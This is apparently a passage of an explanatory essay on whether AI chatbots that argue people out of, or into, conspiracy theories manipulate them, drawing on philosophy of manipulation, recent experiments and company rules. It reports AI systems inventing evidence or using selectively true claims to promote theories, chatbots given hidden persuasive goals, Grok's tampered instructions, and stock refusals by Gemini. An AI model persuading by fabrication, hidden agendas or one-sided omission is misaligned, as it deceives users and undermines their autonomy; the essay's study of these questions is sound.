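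Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, looks instead at what goes wrong in the victim's mind. In his view, as Mitchell and Douglas (2024) summarise it in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, a manipulator gets someone either to adopt an inappropriate mental state, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, or to give a reason more or less weight than it merits. This trickery account applies whether or not the victim notices, so it covers the daughter, who feels guiltier than a holiday warrants.

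The difficult cases for Noggle are those where someone ends up thinking more clearly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe a woman who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight, and who agrees that she shouldn't drink that evening. Her friends secretly plan to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Her thinking isn't faulty, but the three philosophers think her friends manipulated her because they arranged what she saw without her knowledge. Some people would call this sneaky but not manipulative, so it's a less decisive counterexample than the guilt trip. Still, the case resembles that of a chatbot whose operator has secretly told it to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

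Many AI researchers think of manipulation as bypassing reason. Kong, for example, associates manipulation with fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion with slow, deliberate thinking. Klenk discusses a similar account by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on which influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This account seems too broad, since it would count a dentist who plays soft music to calm her patients as manipulative. It also leaves out Gorin's example of a politician who finds out what voters want, gives them arguments for it, and keeps every promise so that they will re-elect him, but cares about none of it. The voters can reflect carefully on his arguments and still be wrong about what he believes.

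Klenk's own account focuses on the influencer, who acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method without regard to whether it will show that person any reasons there are for doing so. Klenk's test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. He first called this disregard "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully.

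One problem with the indifference account is that it counts some harmless warnings as manipulation. A cyclist whose brakes have failed screams at a man in the road. She would make whatever noise moved him fastest, whether or not it helped him see why he should jump, so on this account she manipulates him. Klenk could accept this, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong and expects that parents may often manipulate small children. But then the fact that someone was manipulated is weaker evidence that anyone has grounds for complaint.

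A further problem is that an AI may not be able to care or be indifferent. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that the standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which often can't be found when an algorithm chooses what people see. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a possible answer, which is to look for non-accidental influence, even if nobody intended it, and explain it by what the system optimises for. The debunking and promoting dialogues are easier to assess than a social media feed because somebody wrote the AI's instructions, and we can ask what that person wanted and was willing to let the AI do.

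### What each account implies

| Account | Accurate debunking | Promotion with invented evidence | Promotion with true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence that exploits weaknesses** | Probably not manipulation: the AI argues openly, though its instructions are hidden | Manipulation: people can't see that the evidence is invented | Probably manipulation: people can't see what the AI left out |
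| **Trickery** | Not manipulation, unless it makes people surer than they should be | Manipulation: people come to believe false things | Manipulation: people give the facts too much weight |
| **Bypassing reason** | Not manipulation | Unclear: people do reason, but from false evidence | Not manipulation |
| **Indifference to reasons** | Depends on what the AI would have done without good reasons | Manipulation: the AI uses whatever works | Probably manipulation: the AI picks facts for their effect |

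Most of the accounts count the use of invented evidence as manipulation. The bypassing account is the exception, because the person who heard about the laboratory tests may have thought hard about them. Its defenders can reply that lies subvert reasoning by giving it false information to start from. Mitchell and Douglas reach a similar result by defining a reason as a fact that really counts in favour of something. An invented laboratory test gives nobody a reason to believe in chemtrails, just as telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives him no reason to drink it. So an AI that relies on invented evidence isn't engaged in rational persuasion, even if it sounds as though it is.

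Promotion with true claims is harder to judge, because every statement is accurate even though the conclusion is false. In an example from Mitchell and Douglas, a woman knows that the shop round the corner has closed unexpectedly, but she wants a man to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window confirms this, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and would usually be good evidence. He believes her conclusion because of the reasons she gave, as she intended. By Mitchell and Douglas's definition, she has rationally persuaded him, but they think she has also wronged him.

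If they are right, someone can use rational persuasion to mislead another person deliberately. The bypassing account can't explain what is wrong with this, since the man's reasoning worked properly. The trickery account can, because he falsely assumed that she had told him everything important she knew about the shop, and so trusted the usual opening hours more than he should have. The woman who heard only three facts about the library fire made the same mistake.

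The 2026 experiments show that checking each sentence for accuracy would reveal little about whether an AI was promoting a conspiracy theory or debunking one. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, an automated fact-checker gave the claims an average accuracy of 85.6 out of 100 when GPT-4o was promoting a theory and 89.9 when it was debunking one. The fact-checker rated 5.9 percent of the promoting claims false, compared with 4.0 percent of the debunking claims. But across the four studies it rated 91 percent of the theories themselves false. Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of each claim "local" truth and the accuracy of the conclusion "global" truth.

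The accounts disagree about accurate debunking because the trickery account concerns its effect on the person, who ends up with a better-supported belief, while the indifference account concerns how the AI chose its method. On the indifference account, the conversation was manipulative if the AI gave true reasons only because they were effective, and would have used ridicule or made-up evidence if those had worked better. This is so even if the person heard only good evidence, so the transcript alone can't show whether the conversation was manipulative in this sense.

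### Leaving out the other side

Critics of debunking can also point to what the AI doesn't mention. The researchers told it to persuade people, not to weigh the evidence on both sides. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is arguing with Bob in favour of abortion rights. She knows some facts about how a fetus develops that would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them, so she takes care not to mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

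1. The persuader wants to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the listener might see as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out, because she is afraid it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Anna persuades rationally, since she gives Bob sound arguments for something she believes. She also manipulates him, because she controls what he knows so that he will reach the conclusion she has chosen. Breakey thinks this is wrong for three reasons. Bob hasn't consented to it, and presumably wants to decide with all the evidence he would consider relevant. Anna treats him as someone whose reasoning she must work around. And she takes over a judgment that is his to make, which affects any decision he bases on it. Breakey adds that the practice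 fails a "sunlight test", similar to the publicity test, because it wouldn't work if Bob understood what she was doing.

Rational manipulation can also defeat its own purpose. An AI talking to the mother who thinks that officials are hiding deaths from the measles vaccine might leave out the rare severe allergic reactions to keep her from making too much of them. If she later reads about them on a forum, she may well give up her new belief, since nobody has explained how rare they are or how doctors treat them. She will also have caught the AI hiding a danger of the vaccine, which is what she suspected the officials of doing.

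Some experts might defend the omission because it keeps people from making mistakes. The philosopher Stephen John argues that most people have an idealized view of science, so openness about normal scientific practice can make them doubt important truths such as global warming. He concludes that experts sometimes have good reason to hide how science is normally done. Breakey replies that this would be rational manipulation across a whole system, and that persuaders overrate their own judgment just as their listeners do. He might allow it in a rare and urgent case with very high stakes. His reply is convincing for a chatbot, which can nearly always add a paragraph explaining why a worrying fact is less worrying than it looks.

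Not every omission is rational manipulation. Breakey makes exceptions for known advocates, such as lawyers and salespeople, because people expect them to argue for one side. He also exempts persuaders who run out of time, merely put their best evidence first, or leave out something the listener already knows. Nobody should expect a scientist to bring up pseudoscience, either.

Several of these exceptions apply to the 2024 debunking dialogues. Participants had written down their own evidence, so the AI couldn't hide it from them, and most could soon tell that the AI was arguing against their theory. Lack of time is a weaker excuse, since an AI that writes hundreds of words in each reply has room for the best fact on the other side. Nobody has checked how often it left out such a fact. There may have been nothing important to leave out about the waving flag, but there is a good deal that could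 be left out about a theory like the one that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

Outside an experiment, people's expectations would be harder to judge. Breakey gives the example of someone whose best friend sells cars. Customers expect a one-sided pitch from a salesperson, but she may expect her friend to be frank about a car's faults. A general-purpose chatbot is in a similar position to the friend if people use it every day for frank answers and an operator has secretly told it to argue for one side.

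### Other ways that good reasons can be wrong

Mitchell and Douglas go beyond omission and list five features that can make an influence wrongful. They argue that giving someone real reasons can have any of them. It can interfere with her autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, or harm her. It can also come from someone who lacks the standing to persuade her, as when an acquaintance urges a newly pregnant woman to choose one way or the other before she has had time to think. They call these wrongs *pro tanto*, meaning that a strong enough reason could justify the act.

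They also criticize tailoring a message to its audience. Their example is a politician who seeks votes by promising jobs to conservative workers without mentioning his support for gay rights, then telling a gay and lesbian group about that support without mentioning that he plans to cut AIDS research. The debunking dialogues are tailored too, but an AI that explains the rod to someone who mentioned the flag is answering her, whereas the politician avoids what his listeners would most want to ask him about. The dialogues would be more like his speeches if the AI used what it knew about a person to predict which facts would trouble her, and then left them out.

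Mitchell and Douglas think wrongful rational persuasion is a particular danger online, partly because so much information is available and partly because one message can quickly reach so many people. They imagine someone who collects every real piece of evidence that seems to count against human-caused climate change, including the views of the few qualified sceptics. The collection is weak compared with the evidence on the other side, but it may impress a layperson, and even a small share of the audience may be a lot of people. Their sceptic has to spend time searching and making videos, whereas an AI can assemble a similar case in seconds for any theory a user names, and then answer each person's objections.

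### A fair summary of lopsided evidence

A defender of debunking can reply that the AI sounds one-sided because the evidence is. Nearly all the evidence about the moon landings indicates that they happened, so an honest account of it will sound like advocacy. Mitchell and Douglas make a similar point about a climate expert who wants to convince a sceptic. She can present the evidence for and against human-caused climate change even-handedly and still expect to persuade him, because the evidence for it is so much stronger.

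The library fire example shows why giving both sides equal time would be a mistake. All ten facts together made the rumour about 6 percent likely. If an AI had room for only two facts and chose one from each side, one would double the odds and the other would halve them. A woman who began with no idea whether the rumour was true would stay at 50 percent, so the balanced summary would leave her badly misinformed.

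Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in which weak evidence cancelled out strong evidence. People who learned that 97 percent of climate experts accept that humans are causing climate change, but also saw a petition supposedly signed by 31,000 scientists who doubted it, ended up with about the same average view of the scientific consensus as before.

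But the climate expert in the example mentions the evidence against her view, while the AI in the debunking dialogues had no instruction to do so. Unlike a one-sided summary, which omits the awkward facts, a lopsided summary includes them but gives them little weight. An AI could avoid both one-sidedness and false balance by saying roughly how the evidence divides, giving the best fact on each side and explaining why one side is stronger.

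We can also measure how much an omission matters by how much the listener's belief would change on learning the rest. Someone who had heard only the seven facts against the rumour would still be right to dismiss it after learning the three in its favour, but someone who had heard only those three would drop from 89 percent to 6 on learning the other seven. Debunking a false theory therefore differs from promoting one, even when every claim in both conversations is true. This doesn't excuse an AI that hides facts on purpose, because the AI may be mistaken about which theories are false.

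### Capacity, instruction and content

The difference between informing people and manipulating them can't depend on the AI's capacity to persuade, because GPT-4o moved people about equally far toward a conspiracy theory and away from it. A large change of mind isn't a sign of manipulation either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. The researchers gave each conversation nine scores, using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

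That result partly reflects the detectors, which assess language and may miss subtle steering. It still shows the danger of inferring manipulation from either the size of an effect or the wording of a conversation. Kong plans to have people label about 1,000 comments from r/changemyview as rational persuasion and another 1,000 as manipulation. Such labels could identify threats to a reader's pride or appeals to pity, but they would probably miss the three true facts about the library, because what makes those facts misleading isn't in the text.

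We can learn more from the AI's instructions. Telling it to use only accurate claims removed most of the invented evidence, and whoever writes the instructions is responsible for what they allow. But in Studies 1 and 2 of the 2026 experiments, the debunking and promoting instructions differed almost only in which side the AI argued, and both allowed it to invent evidence. Standard GPT-4o still made false claims less often when debunking (4.5 percent) than when promoting (22.8 percent), probably because debunking was the easier case to make.

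Content also matters, especially the overall impression that the facts create, but it can be good by luck. An AI that argues against every conspiracy theory will usually be right, because most of the theories people name are false. It would give someone who doubts the moon landing good evidence that it happened, but it would argue just as confidently against MKUltra, which was real. The person who doubts the moon landing has no way of knowing that the AI would have argued against her theory whether or not it was true.

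### Would the AI have argued otherwise?

This suggests testing whether the AI would have argued for the other side if the evidence had supported it. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking passes this test if she would drop the advice on learning that cigarettes were harmless. She has an aim, but it depends on the facts. The 2024 instructions did not make the AI's aim depend on the facts.

Klenk's test is whether a persuader would still have used the same method if it had given the listener no reasons. The test here is whether she would still have argued for the same conclusion if it had been false. A persuader can pass either test and fail the other. The woman who shamed her brother out of denying the moon landing might have changed sides if the evidence had changed, but she gave him no reasons. A debater who has to defend whichever side she draws may offer only good arguments, and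 say nothing when she has none, but she didn't choose her side because it was true.

Failing the test is a fault when listeners think the speaker is reporting what the evidence shows, as many people do with a chatbot. They then count the chatbot's agreement or disagreement as evidence, although it would have given the same verdict whatever the evidence showed. A defence lawyer's speech also fails the test, but that isn't a fault, because nobody takes the speech as a report of what she has concluded.

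The models' refusals to promote conspiracy theories are the closest thing to a test of their sensitivity to truth. GPT-4o sometimes declined to promote a theory under the truth constraint, and GPT-5.2 usually declined without one. The models may have been responding to whether a theory was true, or they may have been reluctant to promote anything that resembled a conspiracy theory. The sample included so few true theories that both explanations predict nearly the same behaviour.

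The debunking dialogues under the truth constraint are a little more informative, and less encouraging. GPT-4o argued against the theory in 99.5 percent of them. The automated fact-checker rated 2 percent of theories true across all four studies. If the share was similar in this study, about eight people in the debunking group named a theory the fact-checker would rate true, but GPT-4o declined to argue against the theory in only about two conversations. These numbers are tiny and the fact-checker makes mistakes, but the results suggest that the model rejected conspiracy theories more readily than it defended them, even when told to be accurate.

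### How to measure sensitivity to truth

A better experiment would vary the evidence and keep everything else the same. Researchers could write files about invented events, so that the AI couldn't rely on a theory's reputation. In one version of the library file, seven facts would count against the rumour and three would support it, and the other version would reverse those numbers. The AI would receive one version and an instruction to talk a believer out of the rumour. Raters who hadn't seen the instruction would judge which side the AI took. Giannouris and colleagues ran a similar experiment with stipulated facts, but they always gave the models three facts on each side.

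The simplest score is a subtraction:

*sensitivity = share of conversations arguing against the theory when the evidence is against it − share arguing against it when the evidence supports it*

An AI that argued against the rumour in 95 percent of conversations with the first file and 10 percent with the second would score 95 − 10 = 85 percentage points. One that always argued against it would score 100 − 100 = 0. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this failure. Of every 100 theories in the 2026 experiments, the fact-checker rated about 91 false and 2 true, with the rest in between. An AI that argued against all of them without looking at any evidence would be right in 91 of the 93 clear cases, or 98 percent.

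Researchers could repeat the test with different instructions. If a model scored highly when told to explain what the evidence shows, but near zero when told to debunk, the debunking instruction would be the cause of the low score. If it scored near zero with both, the problem would be in the model. They should also test it with an instruction to promote the theory, since an AI that switches sides only when that means arguing against a conspiracy theory isn't following the evidence.

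A finer version would change one fact at a time and ask the AI how likely the rumour is. In the original file, the right answer is about 6 percent. Without the investigators' finding about the faulty heater, it rises to 11 percent. If they had instead found something that doubled the odds, such as petrol on the floor, it would be 20 percent. An AI that gave the same answer each time would be ignoring the evidence. It would be more worrying if the AI changed its private estimate but told the believer the same thing in every version.

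Independent readers could check what the AI conceals by listing the strongest facts on each side and noting which ones it left out. The researchers could then show participants the missing facts and ask them to rate the theory again. The more their ratings changed, the more their new beliefs would have depended on not knowing those facts.

An AI may handle ten facts in an invented file much better than a real controversy it has to recall from training, so researchers would also need real cases, including lesser-known conspiracies that turned out to be true. A high score would show only that the AI chooses its side based on the evidence. Even if the accounts on r/changemyview had defended only well-supported opinions, it would still have been wrong to persuade people with the story of a rape survivor who didn't exist.

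## Who decides which beliefs an AI may try to change?

Someone has to choose which beliefs a debunking AI argues against. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 study, the AI argued against whatever theory each participant named. This works well for people who doubt the moon landings, but anyone who offers such conversations to the public has to decide which theories the AI should treat as false, and a mistake will affect everyone who talks to it.

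### Conspiracy theories that proved true

Suppose a man in 1970 suspected the CIA of drugging people without their knowledge. The CIA had been doing this since the 1950s under its MKUltra programme, but he could have found almost no public evidence for it. In 1973 the agency's director ordered the files destroyed. Official inquiries revealed the experiments in 1975, and thousands of surviving pages were found two years later. An honest chatbot in 1970 would have correctly told the man that no solid evidence supported his theory, even though the theory was true.

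The published record on smoking was itself misleading. In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and agreed on a joint campaign to cast doubt on research linking smoking to cancer. They paid for studies and experts that kept the question looking open, and many of their internal documents came out only in the 1990s, through lawsuits. A chatbot trained on everything published by 1960 would have learned from the industry's campaign too.

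Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Generalists think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, so learning that a claim is a conspiracy theory gives us some reason to doubt it. Particularists think we have to judge each theory on its own evidence.

Generalists can draw on the philosopher Brian Keeley's 1999 argument that the longer a conspiracy theory goes unproven, the more people its believers have to suspect. Someone who still thinks NASA faked the moon landings must suppose that thousands of engineers, the geologists who studied the rocks and the rival Soviet space programme all kept quiet. Eventually the believer must distrust so many people that they have little reason to trust anyone about anything. Particularists such as Charles Pigden reply that history is full of conspiracies, from the murder of Julius Caesar to Watergate. A habit of dismissing conspiracy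 theories also helps real conspirators, who can deflect an accusation by calling it a conspiracy theory.

The two sides disagree partly because generalists often have a narrower definition in mind, which covers only far-fetched theories or those that contradict the official account. On the neutral definition, the particularists seem right that the label alone can't refute a theory. But it can still affect how likely we consider a theory before examining the evidence. Going by the automated fact-checker's ratings in the 2026 experiments, and leaving out the unclear cases, the odds that a theory is true are 2 to 91, or about 1 to 46. Evidence ten times as likely to turn up if the theory is true than if it is false would raise its probability to only about 18 percent, while evidence a hundred times as likely would raise it to 69 percent. So there is good reason to start out sceptical, but strong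 enough evidence should still change our minds.

Even this starting point is slightly unfair to conspiracy theories, because the fact-checker can recognise only conspiracies that have already been exposed. In 1970 it would have rated claims about MKUltra as false.

Experts can also choose the wrong beliefs to correct when no one is hiding anything. In *Combating disinformation with AI*, Lange and Lechterman give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many experts at first rejected calls for face masks and warned about contaminated surfaces, then reversed both positions. An AI instructed to correct misinformation in the first weeks might have argued against wearing masks.

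### What scale adds

Suppose 1,000 people each try to correct a rumour in conversations with 1,000 others, reaching a million listeners in all. Each persuader has a 5 percent chance of having the facts wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, about 50 of them will mislead about 50,000 listeners.

Now suppose that one AI with the same 5 percent chance of error talks to all million people. It still misleads 50,000 people on average, but it has a 95 percent chance of misleading nobody and a 5 percent chance of misleading everybody. The mistake would also be harder to notice. Someone misled by one of the 50 people will probably meet someone who heard otherwise, but if the AI is wrong, her neighbours will all have heard the same thing, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

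The real contrast is less extreme, because human persuaders read the same newspapers and an AI doesn't give identical answers every time. But its answers can be very similar. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that the AI wrote its whole side of the published 2024 transcripts, 1,401,466 words, under a single instruction. That instruction is about 120 words long.

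Whoever can edit those 120 words has a lot of power. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, *Just Asking Questions*, 2026). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the result was so clumsy. An instruction to be slightly more dismissive of one accusation against one company would be much harder to notice, since each user sees only her own conversations.

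Anthropic raises a related worry in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. People who wanted to seize power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. The same reasoning applies to persuasion, because one person may be enough to change a chatbot's instructions. The tobacco companies, by contrast, needed scientists, publicists and lawyers for their campaign, and some of the people who worked for them eventually talked.

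Widespread use of these dialogues could also make people's opinions less varied, which might do harm even if the AI were usually right. Someone has to take an unlikely suspicion seriously before anyone will look for the documents that prove it. This risk is easy to exaggerate, because most people who believe a false theory never investigate it, and a reporter can investigate a theory without believing it. The experiments measured how much individuals' beliefs changed, not whether fewer people across a society would ask awkward questions.

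### A list of facts in the week after a shooting

Choosing which beliefs to target is hardest just after a shocking event, when rumours spread before investigators know much. Within a week of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, half of Americans in a representative survey had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11 percent believed it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports tests of debunking dialogues in the days after that attack and about a week after Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025.

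The researchers used two versions of Google's Gemini, which had finished training before the events, so they gathered information from news reports and put it in the model's instructions. They say this information fell into three categories: confirmed facts, such as the gunman's name; claims that others had already debunked, such as false identifications of the shooter; and open questions, such as the motive.

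The main results come from 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attack on Trump and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's death. About half had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with the AI. The rest either debated cats versus dogs with it or read a sheet of checked facts about the event.

| What people rated | Debunking dialogue compared with | Trump: extra fall (points) | Kirk: extra fall (points) |
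|---|---|---|---|
| Their own theory | Cats versus dogs | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Their own theory | Fact sheet | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| That there was a cover-up or conspiracy | Cats versus dogs | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| That there was a cover-up or conspiracy | Fact sheet | 3.2 (not significant) | 5.9 |
| That there were hidden or undisclosed factors | Cats versus dogs | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| That there were hidden or undisclosed factors | Fact sheet | 4.5 | 6.2 |

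The conversation itself clearly had an effect, since the fact sheets contained much the same information. But it isn't obvious that every fall in belief in this table was an improvement. In July 2024 nobody had explained the gunman's motive, and officials were still reviewing the security failures. People could reasonably have suspected undisclosed factors, and the AI made participants less inclined to suspect them. The dialogue did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump attack, perhaps because officials had explained so little. After Kirk's death, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the debate about pets, but the difference from the fact sheet was not significant.

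The follow-ups gave mixed results. Suspicion about the second Trump incident was lower, but suspicion about the Michigan church shooting did not differ significantly. In a further analysis, about 12 percent of the change in a person's beliefs about Kirk's death showed up in their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19 percent in their general conspiracy beliefs. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because something else about a person could have influenced both.

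In 34 conversations, the AI also wrongly denied that anyone had murdered Kirk, although its instructions described his death. About 1,000 people had been assigned to the debunking dialogue, so this happened in roughly 3 percent of those conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would include more than 30,000 such denials.

Sorting the claims is also difficult. In the Trump instructions, the researchers wrote that there was no evidence of staging, but they put "false flag", which means much the same thing, under speculative rumours, a heading they say is for open questions. The published Kirk instructions contain confirmed facts and some open questions, but no list of debunked claims.

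The researchers had to do this only once for each event. In a real crisis, someone would have to update the list hour by hour. Official sources can also be wrong. On the evening Kirk died, the FBI's director announced that the "subject" of the investigation was in custody, then said less than two hours later that investigators had released the person. During that time, an AI using a list copied from official statements might have assured people that the police had caught the killer.

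Nobody is an obvious choice to keep such a list. A government would have to judge claims about its own failures, such as the Secret Service's mistakes in the attack on Trump. A technology company may know little about the event and have political interests of its own. News organisations have more practice, but many of the people the AI is meant to reach don't trust them. Whoever maintains the list could at least date each entry, name its source and keep old versions public. The AI could also tell people when its information was last updated, and offer to explain what is known rather than try to talk them out of a suspicion. The Kirk instructions included "Make the strongest case you can", which is odd advice when important facts are still missing.

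### What chatbots do when nobody tells them to persuade

AI companies already influence which conspiracy theories chatbots challenge, even when no one has set up a debunking dialogue. In late 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 questions about each of nine theories. They included both neutral questions ("What are chemtrails?") and leading ones ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?").

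The chatbots gave facts against the theory in 73 percent of replies to neutral questions and 78 percent of replies to leading ones. Perplexity did this most consistently and often pointed to reliable sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 36 questions with a stock refusal. Grok's "Fun Mode" treated the questions as a joke. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it replied that there was "evidence of smoke" and did not say whether he had.

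The chatbots' responses varied greatly by topic. They opposed theories about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birthplace more firmly than the newer rumours about Trump, and they expressed the most disapproval of theories with racist content. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies add protections topic by topic, especially where a bad answer would embarrass them. This is a plausible guess, as the researchers could see only the chatbots' answers and not the companies' rules. If it is right, companies have been choosing which theories their chatbots oppose for years, largely out of public view.

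The assassination of John F. Kennedy was the clearest exception. The chatbots were often noncommittal about it, and FitzGerald and colleagues count such answers as problematic, although they accept that open questions remain. In 1979 a congressional committee concluded that Kennedy was probably killed in a conspiracy, relying heavily on a sound recording that other experts later rejected. A chatbot that presented only the earlier official finding, that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, would sound firmer but leave out this later history.

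FitzGerald and colleagues recommend teaching chatbots to recognise conspiracist ways of asking questions, whatever the topic, and to answer them with firmly anti-conspiracist messages. This would cover rumours too new to be on any list. It is also generalism in practice, and a chatbot taught this way would have treated the man who suspected the CIA in 1970 like someone who doubts the moon landings.

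Companies have since replaced these models, and the study covered only single answers, not long conversations. Popular chatbots mostly did well in NPR and NewsGuard's August 2026 test, so the worst answers from 2024 are a poor guide to current products.

### What the rules allow

Anthropic's constitution has the most detailed current rules on influencing people's beliefs. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It forbids creating false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It therefore forbids paltering, which the truth constraint in the 2026 experiments did not clearly rule out. It also gives Claude a version of the publicity test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they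 found out, that is a warning sign.

Claude can clearly challenge a user's belief about the moon landing if she asks it to. If she hasn't asked, Claude may still tell her that a claim is false, but Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people and could make their opinions more alike. The hard case is a company that builds a product on Claude and secretly tells it to talk users out of conspiracy theories. Companies may restrict Claude's topics and change some of its defaults on political subjects, but they may not have it deceive users in harmful ways. Claude's constitution doesn't mention secret debunking with accurate arguments, but its rule against hidden agendas suggests that Claude should refuse, or at least be open about what it is doing.

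In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people at scale or undermine human autonomy. The 2025 text also told models not to steer users toward an agenda of the models' own, for instance by leaving out relevant facts. This was a change from the first version in 2024, which had a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model can therefore correct a mistake in a user's question without being asked to.

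OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its own products. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A secret instruction to argue against every conspiracy theory would probably break that promise, because it would fix the answer before the model had examined the evidence. The promise doesn't extend to chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

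Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added this risk to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. The manipulation threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. An accurate conversation about the moon landing falls far below that threshold, whether or not the user requested it. The framework isn't designed to settle what a chatbot may say in ordinary conversation.

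Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulation by AI, but only where it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Article 5 would therefore almost certainly allow an accurate debunking dialogue, even an uninvited one. The ban might apply if an AI invented evidence to talk a patient out of a justified suspicion about a dangerous drug.

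| Rule | Debunking the user requested | Debunking the user did not request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Open correction allowed; a hidden campaign probably not |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Correcting a false premise allowed; manipulation forbidden; secret one-sided instructions in ChatGPT probably forbidden |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless it risks severe, large-scale harm |
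| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm |

These are interpretations of general rules, none of which mentions debunking dialogues by name. Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Other language models did the scoring, and both the models and the rules have changed since. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after publishing its new constitution, still promoted conspiracy theories nearly every time researchers told it to, while GPT-5.2 usually refused.

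### Leaving falsehoods alone is also a choice

One response to these problems is to have an outside body judge what AI systems tell people. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed standards of truthfulness for AI and institutions to check whether systems meet them. They also warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. The more people rely on AI for their facts, the more a government or company would gain by controlling the institution that judges those facts.

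Governments are especially awkward judges of conspiracy theories, because many are about them. Lange and Lechterman argue that a state generally has a stronger duty than a private organisation to tolerate misleading speech, partly because free speech helps hold the state to account. Private companies have a different problem, since nobody elected them. OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

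Wardle and colleagues call for an independent advisory board to consider the ethics of trying to persuade people on different topics. A board that had to publish its reasons might have questioned a plan to argue against every theory people named, including true ones. But someone has to appoint the board's members, and they could be as wrong as everyone else about the next conspiracy theory that turns out to be true, as MKUltra did.

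An AI system that refuses to correct falsehoods still affects people, and a company that trains its chatbot to refuse has made that decision for millions of users. FitzGerald and colleagues note in an earlier version of their study that someone who gets a refusal from Gemini may ask Grok instead. If a mother asks whether officials are hiding deaths from the measles vaccine and the chatbot changes the subject, others will still spread the rumour, and her son may go unvaccinated.

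This is a strong reason to answer people's questions, but a weaker reason to pursue people who haven't asked any. A chatbot that tells the mother what the evidence shows, including the vaccine's real risks, has to judge one claim and can give her the sources to check. A campaign to change the minds of everyone who shares her fear needs someone to choose which theory to target, identify its believers and decide when their minds have changed enough. Answering questions already gives a company considerable influence over what people believe, but a campaign would give it much more, and the company's mistakes would reach people who never asked for its opinion.
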